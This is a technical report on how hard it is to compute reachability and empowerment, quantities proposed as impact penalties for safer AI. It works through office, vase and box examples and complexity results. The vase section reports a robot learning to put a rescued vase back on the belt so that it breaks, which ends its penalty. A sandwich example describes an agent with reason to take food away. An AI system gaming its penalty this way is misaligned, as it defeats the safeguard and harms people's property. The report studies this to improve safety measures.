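# The computational complexity of reachability and empowerment in large and partially observable environments

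## Background: the quantities to be computed, and what it means for a calculation to be hard

Reachability and empowerment measure what an agent, whether a person or a machine, can do in its surroundings. Reachability is about which situations the agent can bring about, and with what probability. Empowerment comes from information theory and measures, in bits, how much the agent's choice of actions can affect what it later senses. Both quantities appear in proposals for safer AI that would penalise a system for actions that reduce what it, or somebody else, can still do. Such a penalty is only usable if a computer can calculate it. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory calculations need. In some cases these quantities take a fraction of a second to compute, and in others no algorithm can compute them.

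### A locked door

A person is standing in an office in a building with eight rooms. An open doorway leads to a storeroom, and a door leads to a hall. The other five rooms open off the hall. An AI system can lock the door to the hall, and the person has no key.

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. Here it consists of which room the person is in and whether the door is locked, so there are 8 × 2 = 16 states (the example ignores the AI's position). An *action* is a choice that can change the state. The person has eight actions, one for each room, such as "go to the hall" or "go to the storeroom". If no open doorway connects the chosen room to the current one, the person stays where they are. The *horizon*, written n, is the number of steps one looks ahead.

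A *reachable-state count* is the number of distinct states an agent can reach, either within a horizon of n steps or at all. With the door unlocked, the person can be in any of three rooms after one step and any of eight after two, but locking it limits them to two rooms however long they walk. Taking the base-2 logarithm of a count converts it to bits, with one bit for each doubling. At n = 2, the lock therefore reduces the count from 8 to 2, or from 3 bits to 1. At n = 1, it reduces the count only from 3 to 2, a loss of about 0.6 bits, so someone who looked only one step ahead would underestimate how much the lock restricts the person.

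An *option-impact measure* is a number for how much an action changes what an agent can still do, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The loss of 2 bits is one such number. A better-known measure is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed as a way to keep a learning agent from doing needless damage on the way to its goal. For every state x, they compare how reachable x is from the baseline state with how reachable it is from the actual one. A loss counts, a gain counts as zero, and the measure is the average over all states:

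d = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(baseline; x) − R(actual; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and in the simplest version R is 1 for a reachable state and 0 for an unreachable one. Krakovna and colleagues apply the formula to the acting agent's own options, but one can also apply it to those of the person in the office. Over the eight rooms, it gives 6/8 = 0.75. Over the 16 full states, it gives 8/16 = 0.5, because the person can no longer reach any of the eight states in which the door is unlocked, and the two states they gain do not offset this loss. The result therefore depends on what the designer treats as a state.

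The choice of baseline also matters. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a person about to eat a sandwich. Eating it rules out every other use of it, so an agent rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to take the sandwich away. The agent loses that reason if outcomes are compared with what would have happened had it done nothing, since the person would have eaten the sandwich anyway. Krakovna objected to using empowerment alone as an impact measure because it needs such a baseline.

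### Chance and hidden information

Every action in the building has one certain result. Most environments of interest involve chance, and the standard model for them is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the agent sees the current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. Suppose the person does have a key, but it is worn, so it opens the lock with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks off in it.

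A *policy* is a rule for choosing each action based on what the agent has observed so far. The *reachability value* of a set of target states is the highest probability with which any policy eventually reaches it. After the AI locks the door, the reachability value of the hall is 0.9. All eight rooms can still be reached with some probability, so counting the reachable rooms shows no loss. If R now stands for these probabilities, relative reachability shows a small loss of 0.6/8 = 0.075, because six rooms each lose 0.1.

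The person may also be unable to tell whether the door is locked. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives only observations that may not reveal the state. The agent therefore has a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it may be in, given its past actions and observations. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule for updating the belief. When the hidden fact does not change, as with the lock here, the new probability of each state is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observation in that state, rescaled so that the total is 1.

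Suppose the person starts out thinking the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and an unreliable lamp beside it shows red with probability 0.8 if the door is locked and 0.2 if it is not. After one red reading, the person's belief that the door is locked is 0.8. After two, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and each further red reading raises it. A single yes-or-no fact can therefore lead to infinitely many different beliefs. Much of the difficulty of POMDPs comes from this, because a good policy has to cover all the beliefs that may come up.

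### Empowerment as a count, and when it stops being one

Empowerment is like a signalling game in which a person plans a sequence of n moves in advance and carries it out, and a friend who sees only the final room tries to read a message from it. Empowerment over n steps is the length, in bits, of the longest message the person could send on average with the best code. The formal definition uses the capacity of a noisy communication channel.

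In a deterministic world, empowerment can be computed by counting. There are 8 × 8 = 64 two-step plans in the building, but plans that end in the same room send the same message. The best code picks one plan for each reachable room and uses these plans equally often. With the door open, this distinguishes eight messages, or 3 bits, and no code can do better because the friend can see only eight different outcomes. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that n-step empowerment in a discrete deterministic environment is the logarithm of the number of states reachable in n steps. In an example from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), an agent on an open grid that can move up, down, left or right has 2 bits of one-step empowerment.

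Noise can make empowerment lower than the logarithm of the number of reachable states. If every action dropped the person into one of the eight rooms at random, all eight would still be reachable, but the empowerment would be 0 bits because the friend would learn nothing about the plan from the room. Salge and colleagues point out that if the agent on the grid has no idea where it is, it also has no empowerment by its own estimate, because it cannot predict what its sensors will read after any move.

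Definitions also differ in what the friend sees. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) considers a human acting beside a robot and defines empowerment using the human's whole path, where each action can depend on what has happened so far. In deterministic cases, this empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. The person in the office has 12 two-step paths with the door open and 4 with it locked, so locking it reduces their empowerment by log₂(12/4), or about 1.6 bits, compared with 2 bits under the end-state version.

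### Listed and rule-given environments

How hard these quantities are to compute depends heavily on how the environment is written down. A *listed* environment is an explicit table of all its states and transitions. The building's table has 16 rows, and a program can follow its entries to find everything the person can reach.

A *rule-given* environment is a short program or circuit over variables. For example, a larger building might have 100 doors, each locked or unlocked. The 100 on-off variables and a rule for what each key does fit on one page. But the doors alone have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer examining a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to finish. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that, in general, a full transition matrix is impractical for a large number of variables, while a description of only which variables influence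 which can often stay about as short as the list of variables.

The rules can include chance. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk illustrate this with a sand castle in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. The variables are "moat" and "castle", and an attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. These probabilities form a small decision tree, and one such tree for each variable and action replaces the whole table. A companion paper, *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013), uses a circuit of logic gates that takes two states as input and outputs the probability of moving from the first to the second.

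Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so whether an algorithm counts as fast depends on how the environment is described. An algorithm that visits every state once is fast when the environment is given as a table, because the input already lists every state. When the environment is given as a page of rules, the same algorithm takes exponential time, because the input is much shorter than the list of states. Converting the rules into a table first would not help, because the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

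### What "hard" means

The most severe kind of hardness is undecidability. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however much time and memory it may use. A quantity is *uncomputable* if no algorithm can compute it for every input. Both terms describe the general problem, so any one building still has a definite answer, which somebody may well find by a method suited to that building. The reachability value can be computed in polynomial time for a listed MDP, as Fijalkow and colleagues note, but no algorithm can compute it for every listed POMDP.

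Where algorithms do exist, theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they need. Five classes matter most here.

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can settle in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the questions where a "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as whether any setting of the variables satisfies a logical formula.
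- #P ("sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many settings satisfy the formula.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME, which some authors write EXP, contains the questions that an algorithm can settle in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input's length.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in the class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is *complete* for it, and so is among the hardest problems there. *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) gives the standard illustration. Deciding whether one state is reachable from another in a deterministic world is complete for NLOGSPACE, a class inside P, when the input is a list, and PSPACE-complete when the input is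 a set of rules. When transitions are random and the question is whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability, Littman and colleagues report that the problem is P-complete for lists and EXPTIME-complete for rules. They also found a problem about evaluating loosely ordered plans that is in the same class for both kinds of input, so replacing a list with rules does not always raise the complexity.

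These labels give different degrees of certainty that a problem is hard. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE, though nearly everyone expects that it does. A PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if every other problem in PSPACE has one too.

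A third kind of statement is more precise but less secure. It says that a problem needs a particular running time, such as roughly the square of the input's length, if a hypothesis about the running time of another problem is true. Several of the best-known hypotheses of this kind were refuted in October 2026, as Chukhin (2026) recounts in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the bounds still hold, slightly weakened, under an older hypothesis. Completeness for PSPACE or EXPTIME does not depend on the refuted hypotheses.

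These statements all concern the worst case, meaning that any fast algorithm fails on some inputs. They don't establish how common such inputs are. Large problems can still be easy. If the person in the large building held every key and could turn any lock from where they stood, all 2¹⁰⁰ settings would be reachable, and we could tell without visiting any of them. Programs that search for satisfying settings of logical formulas often succeed quickly on large practical problems, but occasionally take exponential time. It is unclear how much this should reassure an AI designer, because a system under an impact penalty has some influence over which situations arise, so the inputs may not be typical.

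An approximate answer may take much less computation than an exact one, or no less. For a POMDP, no algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the reachability value to within 1/3. Estimating the number of satisfying settings of a formula to within a factor of two is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the estimate must distinguish zero from one. Empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of a count, so a count that is wrong by a factor of two changes it by only one bit. That error can still matter for an option-impact measure, which subtracts one empowerment value from another. If each value may be off by one bit in either direction, the difference may be off by two bits, which is as much as the person in the office example lost when the AI locked the door.

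## Counting reachable states when every state can be listed

Relative reachability is a convenient first case, because Krakovna and colleagues tested it in grid worlds small enough for a program to keep every pair of states in a table. The measure averages, over all states x, how much less reachable x is than it would have been from a baseline state. Their full version adds a discount, so that a state counts as less reachable the longer it takes to get there. R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᵣ^T that any policy achieves, where T is the number of steps from x to y and γᵣ is a number just below or equal to 1. It obeys a recursion:

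R(y; y) = 1, and otherwise R(x; y) = γᵣ · maxₐ Σ_z p(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. With γᵣ = 1, R is the reachability value of y.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

One of the test worlds has a conveyor belt carrying a vase, which breaks if it gets to the end. A robot earns a reward for taking the vase off. A version with three states shows how the calculation goes. The vase is on the belt, on a table, or broken, and the robot can lift it from the belt to the table, put it back, or do nothing. If the robot does nothing while the vase is on the belt, the vase breaks. With γᵣ = 1, R has these values:

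| From | To belt | To table | To broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. If the robot lifts the vase off the belt, the baseline state is the one with the broken vase. When γᵣ is below 1, this baseline penalizes the robot for keeping the vase safe. Breaking the vase from the table takes two steps, so with γᵣ = 0.99 the broken state has a reachability of about 0.98 from the table and 1 from the baseline. Averaged over three states, the penalty for this difference is only about 0.007, but it applies at every step while the vase is safe. The robot can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after getting its reward, as the robot in the experiment learned to do.

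The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action, with all its earlier actions unchanged. With this baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 0.007 once, when it lifts the vase. If it then leaves the vase alone, the actual state matches the baseline and the penalty is zero.

Putting the vase back needs a further correction. The baseline is then the table and the actual state is the belt. With γᵣ = 1 their rows in the table are identical, so the plain formula gives no penalty, even though the vase is about to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore follow both states forward under inaction and average R along the way:

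RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · R(sₖ; x)

where sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s, and γ is a second discount. From the table nothing changes, so RV is 1 for all three targets. From the belt the vase breaks after one step. With γ = 0.9, RV is then 0.1 for "belt" and "table" and 1 for "broken", and the penalty is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6.

These two moves have already used all nine entries of the table. A simpler measure, *unreachability*, is 1 − R(actual; baseline) and needs only one entry per comparison. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a world where a robot has to push a box out of its way, either sideways or into a corner where the box gets stuck. Both pushes make the earlier state unreachable, so both receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the robot took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability sums over all states, which takes more computation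 but gives the corner push a larger penalty because it makes more states unreachable. Under this measure, the robot pushed the box sideways.

A robot that is still learning may try any action in any state, so it needs R for every ordered pair of states. The program in the experiments filled in this table from experience, starting with a table in which each state could reach only itself. Whenever the robot moved from s to t, the program updated R(x; y) for every x that could reach s and every y that t could reach. With N states, one new transition can change up to N² entries. This shortcut assumes that actions are deterministic. If their results depend on chance, a program has to solve the recursion separately for each target y. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is intractable in any environment more complex than a grid world.

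### One search, or one from every state

With deterministic transitions and no discounting, and ignoring the forward averaging, relative reachability is the number of states reachable from the baseline but not from the actual state, divided by N. Often the actual state is reachable from the baseline, because the agent could have waited a step and then acted. The measure is then the number of states reachable from the baseline minus the number reachable from the actual state, all divided by N.

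Counting the states reachable from one chosen state is fast. A program starts with that state, marks each state that a transition leads to, and continues from the newly marked states until it finds no more. It follows each transition at most once, so with N states and M transitions, the time is at worst proportional to N + M. In a world with a million states and ten transitions from each, that is about ten million steps, or a hundredth of a second on a machine that follows a billion transitions per second.

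The obvious way to get the counts for all states is to run a search from each one, which takes time MN. For the same world, this takes 10¹³ steps, or just under three hours. A world with a billion states and ten transitions from each would take over 300 years.

The main alternative is matrix multiplication. The environment can be written as an N × N matrix of zeros and ones, with a one wherever the column's state is reachable from the row's in at most one step. Squaring this matrix shows which states are reachable within two steps, squaring the result covers four steps, and about log₂ N squarings cover everything. This takes roughly N^ω operations, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Borassi (2018) used ω = 2.373 in *A Note on the Complexity of Computing the Number of Reachable Vertices*. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm with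 an exponent of 9/4, following an earlier proof by OpenAI that ω is at most 9/4. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that OpenAI has since announced a proof that no smaller exponent is possible over any field. That lower bound applies to arithmetic, but reachability needs only "and" and "or", so the bound does not rule out a faster method for reachability.

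The new exponent makes little difference for the environments considered here. N^2.25 is smaller than MN only if M exceeds N^1.25, which for a million states means more than about 30 transitions per state. The algorithm is also impractical because its hidden constants are enormous.

Counting is easier in some environments. Borassi, Crescenzi and Habib (2018) note in *Into the Square* that two states that can reach each other have the same count, and that a program can find all groups of such states in linear time. In a world where every action is reversible, there is a single group and every count is N. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from irreversible changes, which are also what an impact penalty is meant to penalize. Borassi, Crescenzi and Habib also give an algorithm that works backwards from the dead ends, merging lists of reachable states. It takes time N^(5/3) when the total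 number of reachable pairs is proportional to N. But an agent with many options at most states has far more reachable pairs than that.

These methods all list the reachable states and then count them. Only the counts are needed, so a method that could compute them without the lists would be enough.

### Borassi's reduction

Borassi gave a reason to think that skipping the lists can't save much time. The argument reduces k-SAT, a problem believed to be hard, to a counting problem, so a fast counting method would also solve k-SAT quickly. The input to k-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins at most k variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Trying all settings of v variables takes about 2^v steps.

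The reduction splits the variables into two halves and builds a graph in three layers.

- On the left is a point for each setting of the first half of the variables, 2^(v/2) points in all.
- In the middle is a point for each clause.
- On the right is a point for each setting of the second half, again 2^(v/2) points.

An arrow runs from a left point to each clause that its half-setting fails to make true, and from a clause to each right point whose half-setting fails to make that clause true. A left point can therefore reach a right point exactly when their half-settings together leave some clause false. If there is no path between them, the two half-settings satisfy the whole formula, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some left point cannot reach at least one right point.

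Borassi's example has the variables x₁, x₂ on the left and y₁, y₂ on the right, and three clauses: "not x₁, or y₂"; "x₁, or not y₁, or y₂"; and "x₁, or x₂, or not y₁". The left point where x₁ is false and x₂ is true makes the first and third clauses true, so its only arrow goes to the second. That clause has one arrow, to the right point where y₁ is true and y₂ is false. The left point therefore reaches two points besides itself. Subtracting the one clause leaves one of the four right points, so any of the other three completes a satisfying setting. The same subtraction works for every left point, so the reachable-state counts are enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

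The graph is much smaller than the list of full settings. With 40 variables, it has about a million points on each side, compared with about a trillion full settings. The number of arrows M is at most 2 · 2^(v/2) times the number of clauses, which for fixed k is at most polynomial in v. An algorithm that found all the counts in time M^(2−ε), for some fixed ε > 0, would therefore decide satisfiability in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps, times a polynomial. This would contradict the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH), the hypothesis that for every δ > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time (2 − δ)^v. If SETH is true, no method can be much faster than a separate search from every state on graphs like these, where M is only slightly larger than N.

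The graph has no cycles and is only two steps deep, so limiting the horizon to two steps makes the problem no easier, provided that some states have very many successors, as the clauses do here.

The result also applies to relative reachability. The reduction adds a starting state with a transition to every other state, and a "do nothing" action that leaves every state unchanged. The stepwise baseline for a first move is then the starting state, from which every state is reachable, so the penalty for moving to s is 1 minus the fraction of states reachable from s. A fast algorithm for the penalties of all first moves would therefore also give all the counts quickly.

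### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypotheses

SETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that counts the satisfying settings of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k, in a time that Brunner and colleagues give as

2^O(v · log log v / √(log v))

The exponent grows more slowly than v, so the algorithms refute both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the claim that 3-SAT needs time 2^(εv) for some fixed ε > 0. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports that the proof checker Lean verified OpenAI's refutation. The ratio of the exponent to v falls very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 970,000.

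Borassi's theorem that a fast counting algorithm would refute SETH is still true, but SETH has since been refuted, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists. The refutation doesn't supply one either. The reduction turns formulas into graphs, and most graphs don't come from formulas in this way, so a fast method for formulas doesn't give a fast method for them.

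The graph depends on little that is specific to logic. Each half-setting can be written as a binary vector with a 1 for each clause it fails to make true. The question is then an instance of the *Orthogonal Vectors* problem, which asks, given two collections of N binary vectors with d coordinates, whether some vector from the first and some vector from the second have no coordinate where both are 1. Any instance becomes a reachability problem on a graph with the first collection on the left, the coordinates in the middle, the second collection on the right, and a left-to-right arrow between a vector and each coordinate where it has a 1. A left vector reaches a right vector exactly when they are *not* orthogonal. There are at most 2Nd arrows, so counting in time M^(2−ε) would solve Orthogonal Vectors in time N^(2−ε) times a polynomial in d.

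The conjecture that no algorithm does this is called the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture in moderate dimension. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) state it in this form in *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture*. SETH implies the conjecture but is not implied by it, so the conjecture can be true even if SETH is false. Chukhin reports that a stronger version, for vectors with only c · log N coordinates, is still open. The best known algorithm for that version takes time N^(2−1/O(log c)), so its advantage over checking all pairs disappears as c grows. Chukhin also proved unconditionally that circuits of any fixed depth need nearly N² gates when the number of coordinates is a suitable power of log N. This is only partial evidence for the conjecture, because ordinary programs can do things that fixed-depth circuits cannot.

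A second open hypothesis would also suffice, with almost no change to Borassi's proof. SETH concerns clauses of bounded length, but the reduction uses that bound only to limit the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues point to an older hypothesis without the bound, which states that no algorithm can decide whether a formula with v variables and m clauses of any length is satisfiable in time 2^((1−ε)v) times a polynomial in m, for any ε > 0. Applying the same three-layer graph construction to these formulas shows that counting reachable states in time M^(2−ε) would refute this hypothesis.

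Brunner and colleagues favour the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, as a successor to ETH. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. It does not help here, because even a linear-time counting algorithm would only give a method for k-SAT that takes about 2^(v/2) steps. Such a method is consistent with the hypothesis, and for large v it is slower than the new algorithms.

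It is hard to say how much confidence the quadratic bound still deserves, because SETH was a large part of the case for the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. Chukhin also recounts that in the same month Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted another well-known conjecture about quadratic time, on whether three of n given integers sum to zero. Their algorithm takes time n^1.9992. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture could be refuted in the same way, but an improvement of that size would hardly matter to someone computing an impact penalty. With ten billion transitions, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 2% of the work, even if the hidden constants are the same.

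### Estimating all the counts at once

Approximate counts take far less computation, and this does not depend on any hypothesis. Edith Cohen published the standard method in 1997. It gives every state a random number between 0 and 1 and finds, for each state, the smallest number among the states it can reach. This minimum tends to be smaller when more states are reachable, and it averages 1/(c + 1) for c reachable states. For the person in the office, the average is 1/9 when the door is open and eight rooms are reachable, and 1/3 when the door is locked and only two are.

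A program can find all these minima in a single pass. It searches backwards from the state with the smallest number, marking every state that can reach it. It then repeats this from the state with the next smallest number, stopping wherever it reaches a state that is already marked. The program marks each state only once, so apart from sorting the numbers, a round takes about as long as one search. Averaging over many rounds with fresh random numbers makes the estimates more accurate, and 100 rounds give a typical error of about 10%. Kogan and Parter (2026), in *Õ(1)-Depth Parallel Reachability Faster than Transitive Closure*, state that with high probability every estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count, and that for fixed ε the work is linear in M up to logarithmic factors.

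For a billion states with ten transitions each, 100 rounds take about 10¹² steps, or 17 minutes on the machine that would need over 300 years for exact counts. This speedup does not contradict Borassi's reduction, because the reduction depends on determining whether a left point reaches all of the right points or all but one, and an estimate with a 10% error is too imprecise for that.

An impact penalty has a similar problem because it depends on the difference between what two states can reach. If two counts of about a billion are each off by 10%, their difference may be off by 200 million. Using the same random numbers for both states helps a good deal. The baseline's minimum is then smaller than the actual state's only if it belongs to a state that the action has put out of reach. When the baseline can reach everything the actual state can, the share of rounds in which this happens equals,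 on average, the share of states lost. But if an action cuts off a thousand states out of a billion, this happens in about one round in a million, and a million rounds would take about four months. Those thousand states might be the only ones in which a person gets out of the building. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. A weighted version of the sketch could then find such a loss sooner, but someone would first have to supply the weights.

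Like exact counts, the sketches also ignore probability, so they would miss the small loss that a worn key causes. Each round takes near-linear time but still has to go through the whole list of transitions, which is feasible for a billion states but not for the building with 100 lockable doors.

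## Counting reachable states when the environment is given by rules

A building with 100 lockable doors has 2¹⁰⁰ door settings, too many for any program to go through a list of its transitions. The program instead gets the rules as a circuit that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Even when no transition is random, deciding from the circuit whether one state can reach another is hard, and counting the reachable states is harder still.

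### Whether one state can be reached

When a circuit gives the transitions, deciding whether one state can reach another is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem can be solved with polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE.

The first part follows from a theorem Walter Savitch proved in 1970. To find out whether state a can reach state b within 2ʲ steps, a program tries every state m as a halfway point. It checks whether a reaches m in half as many steps, then reuses the same memory to check whether m reaches b. Each check splits in the same way until only single steps are left. In the building, the shortest route between two settings has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the splitting goes 100 levels deep. The program stores three settings of 100 bits at each level, for a total of about 30,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. But the running time can reach about 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ steps.

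Hirahara and Ohsaka (2024), in *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems*, give a short proof that testing reachability is PSPACE-hard. The environment is a computer running any program that uses a limited amount of memory, and a state is the contents of the memory together with the current place in the program. The only rule is that the computer carries out its next step, which a small circuit can express because one step changes very little. If the program accepts its input, the environment moves to a goal state and stays there. If it rejects, the environment returns to the start and repeats the run forever. The goal is therefore reachable exactly when the program accepts, so a fast test for reachability would quickly answer every question in PSPACE.

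The agent in this environment has no choices. The problem is still hard because the agent's path may pass through exponentially many states, and nobody knows a general way to find where it leads without following it.

Reversible moves make counting easy in a listed environment, but they do not help when the environment is given by rules. In Hirahara and Ohsaka's version of the problem, the agent may also step backwards. The goal leads only to itself, so if any mix of forward and backward steps reaches it, running the computer forwards also reaches it.

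They also describe a more natural problem with reversible moves. The states are the settings of variables that satisfy a logical formula, and the agent flips one variable at a time, keeping the formula true. One of their three-variable formulas rules out only the settings 110, 101 and 011. From 100, the agent can reach 000, 010 and 001, but not 111, because every setting one flip away from 111 is forbidden. For formulas in general, deciding whether a route exists between two settings is PSPACE-complete. Hirahara and Ohsaka proved that the problem stays hard even if the agent may break some clauses on the way and only has to come close to the best possible route.

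The rules can also be very simple. In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Synchronous Dynamical Systems*, Eiben, Ganian and colleagues (2023) proved that reachability is PSPACE-complete for networks of on-off variables that all update at once, even if each variable depends on at most three others and the network is almost a tree. Their proof uses a chain in which each variable depends only on itself and the one before it. The first variable flips at every step, and the second turns on if the two were equal and off otherwise. Starting from 00, the pair goes through 11, 01 and 10 before returning to 00. A chain of 200 variables built in a similar way passes through 2¹⁰¹ different states. Eiben and colleagues also found an algorithm that is fast for networks without long paths, where such chains cannot occur.

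Deciding whether a state is reachable is easier when the horizon is short. If the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the rules, a list of actions that leads to the state is a short certificate, so the problem is in NP. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) report in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* that it is NP-complete.

### A gate that depends on a formula

The following example, constructed for this report, shows that counting reachable states is hard even with a short horizon. It uses a logical formula with v variables. An agent spends its first v steps setting v bits, which give the values of those variables. It spends the next k steps setting k free bits that have no effect on the formula. The last step is a gate that leaves the state unchanged if the chosen values make the formula true. Otherwise, it sends the agent to a single sink state, regardless of the free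 bits.

Let s be the number of settings that satisfy the formula. Each of them leads to 2ᵏ end states, one for each way of setting the free bits, and every other setting leads to the sink. The number of possible end states is therefore

s · 2ᵏ + 1

If every setting satisfies the formula, no setting leads to the sink, so the count does not include the extra 1. If no setting satisfies it, the sink is the only end state and the count is 1. For example, suppose the formula is "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true" and there are three free bits. Then s is 2, and the agent can end in 2 · 8 + 1 = 17 states.

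One free bit is enough to recover s from the count. With k = 1, the count is the odd number 2s + 1, unless every setting satisfies the formula, in which case it is the even number 2^(v+1). A program that counted end states exactly could therefore count satisfying settings, so exact counting is #P-hard. The proof does not rely on ETH, so the refutation of that hypothesis does not affect the result.

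With many free bits, even a rough estimate is hard to compute. Suppose the formula has 100 variables and there are 10,000 free bits. The base-2 logarithm of the count is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 10,000 if it is satisfiable. An estimate with an error of less than 5,000 bits would tell these cases apart and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. Adding more free bits makes the permitted error larger. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the logarithm to within 49% of the number of bits in the state. The same gate could also restrict a second agent whose options a designer wants to protect.

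The example counts only the states at the end of the horizon. For a count that also includes the states visited along the way, the gate can come before the free bits. An agent then reaches more than 2ᵏ states if it can pass the gate, and at most 2^(v+1) if it cannot.

With an unlimited horizon, the gate can depend on the outcome of a whole computation, such as the one in Hirahara and Ohsaka's proof. An algorithm that roughly estimated the logarithm of the number of reachable states could then solve any problem in PSPACE. An exact count needs only polynomial memory, since a program can test each state in turn with Savitch's method and keep a tally. Rough estimates and exact counts are therefore about equally hard in this case.

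### Counting paths and counting states

In the gate example, counting action sequences is easier than counting states, but the result is useless because there are 2^(v+k) sequences whatever the formula is. The small version has 32 sequences but only 17 end states, because 16 of the sequences end in the same state, the sink.

Counting only the sequences that reach a given goal is harder. Speck and colleagues report that it is #P-complete when the sequences have polynomially bounded length. In one of their examples, a researcher has to wake up and give a talk, with or without getting ready first. This gives two plans, but both end in the same goal state.

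The class #P is better suited to counting paths than to counting states. A #P function counts certificates that a machine can check one at a time. The certificate that a state is reachable is an action sequence, and many sequences may lead to the same state. To count each state once, the machine would have to accept only one of these sequences, such as the first in alphabetical order. But checking that no earlier sequence leads to the same state may take a long search.

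*On Counting and Approximation*, by Köbler, Schöning and Toran, introduced a class of functions for such counts, now called span-P. A machine can guess a sequence of actions, simulate the environment and print the end state. A #P function counts the machine's successful guesses, while a span-P function counts its different outputs, so the number of states reachable at a polynomial horizon is in span-P. If the environment involves chance, the machine also guesses the chance outcomes.

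Counting reachable states is also among the hardest problems in span-P. Any guessing machine can be turned into an environment where the agent's actions are the machine's guesses and the last step erases everything except the output. Each end state then corresponds to a different output, except for one sink state for failed guesses.

Every #P function is also a span-P function. According to *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2025), the two classes are equal if and only if UP = NP. UP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has exactly one certificate. *Descriptive Complexity for Counting Complexity Classes* (2018) notes the general belief that span-P is strictly larger.

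### Approximate counting with a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability solver searches for variable settings that make a logical formula true, so a designer who wants to count states with one must first write the environment as a formula. Speck and colleagues describe the standard method, which uses one variable for each state variable at each step and one for each action at each step. Clauses fix the initial state, allow only one action at a time, and make each state follow from the one before. For the building with 100 doors and a horizon of 50 steps, this takes 5,100 variables for the doors alone.

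The number of reachable states is the number of different combinations of values that the last 100 door variables take across the solutions. *Projected Model Counting* (Aziz, Chu et al., 2015) studies problems like this, where only some of the variables matter for the count. One of the paper's exact methods tries values for those variables first and, for each combination, stops searching as soon as it finds one way to fill in the rest. This avoids going through all the action sequences that lead to the same state, but the number of states may still be enormous.

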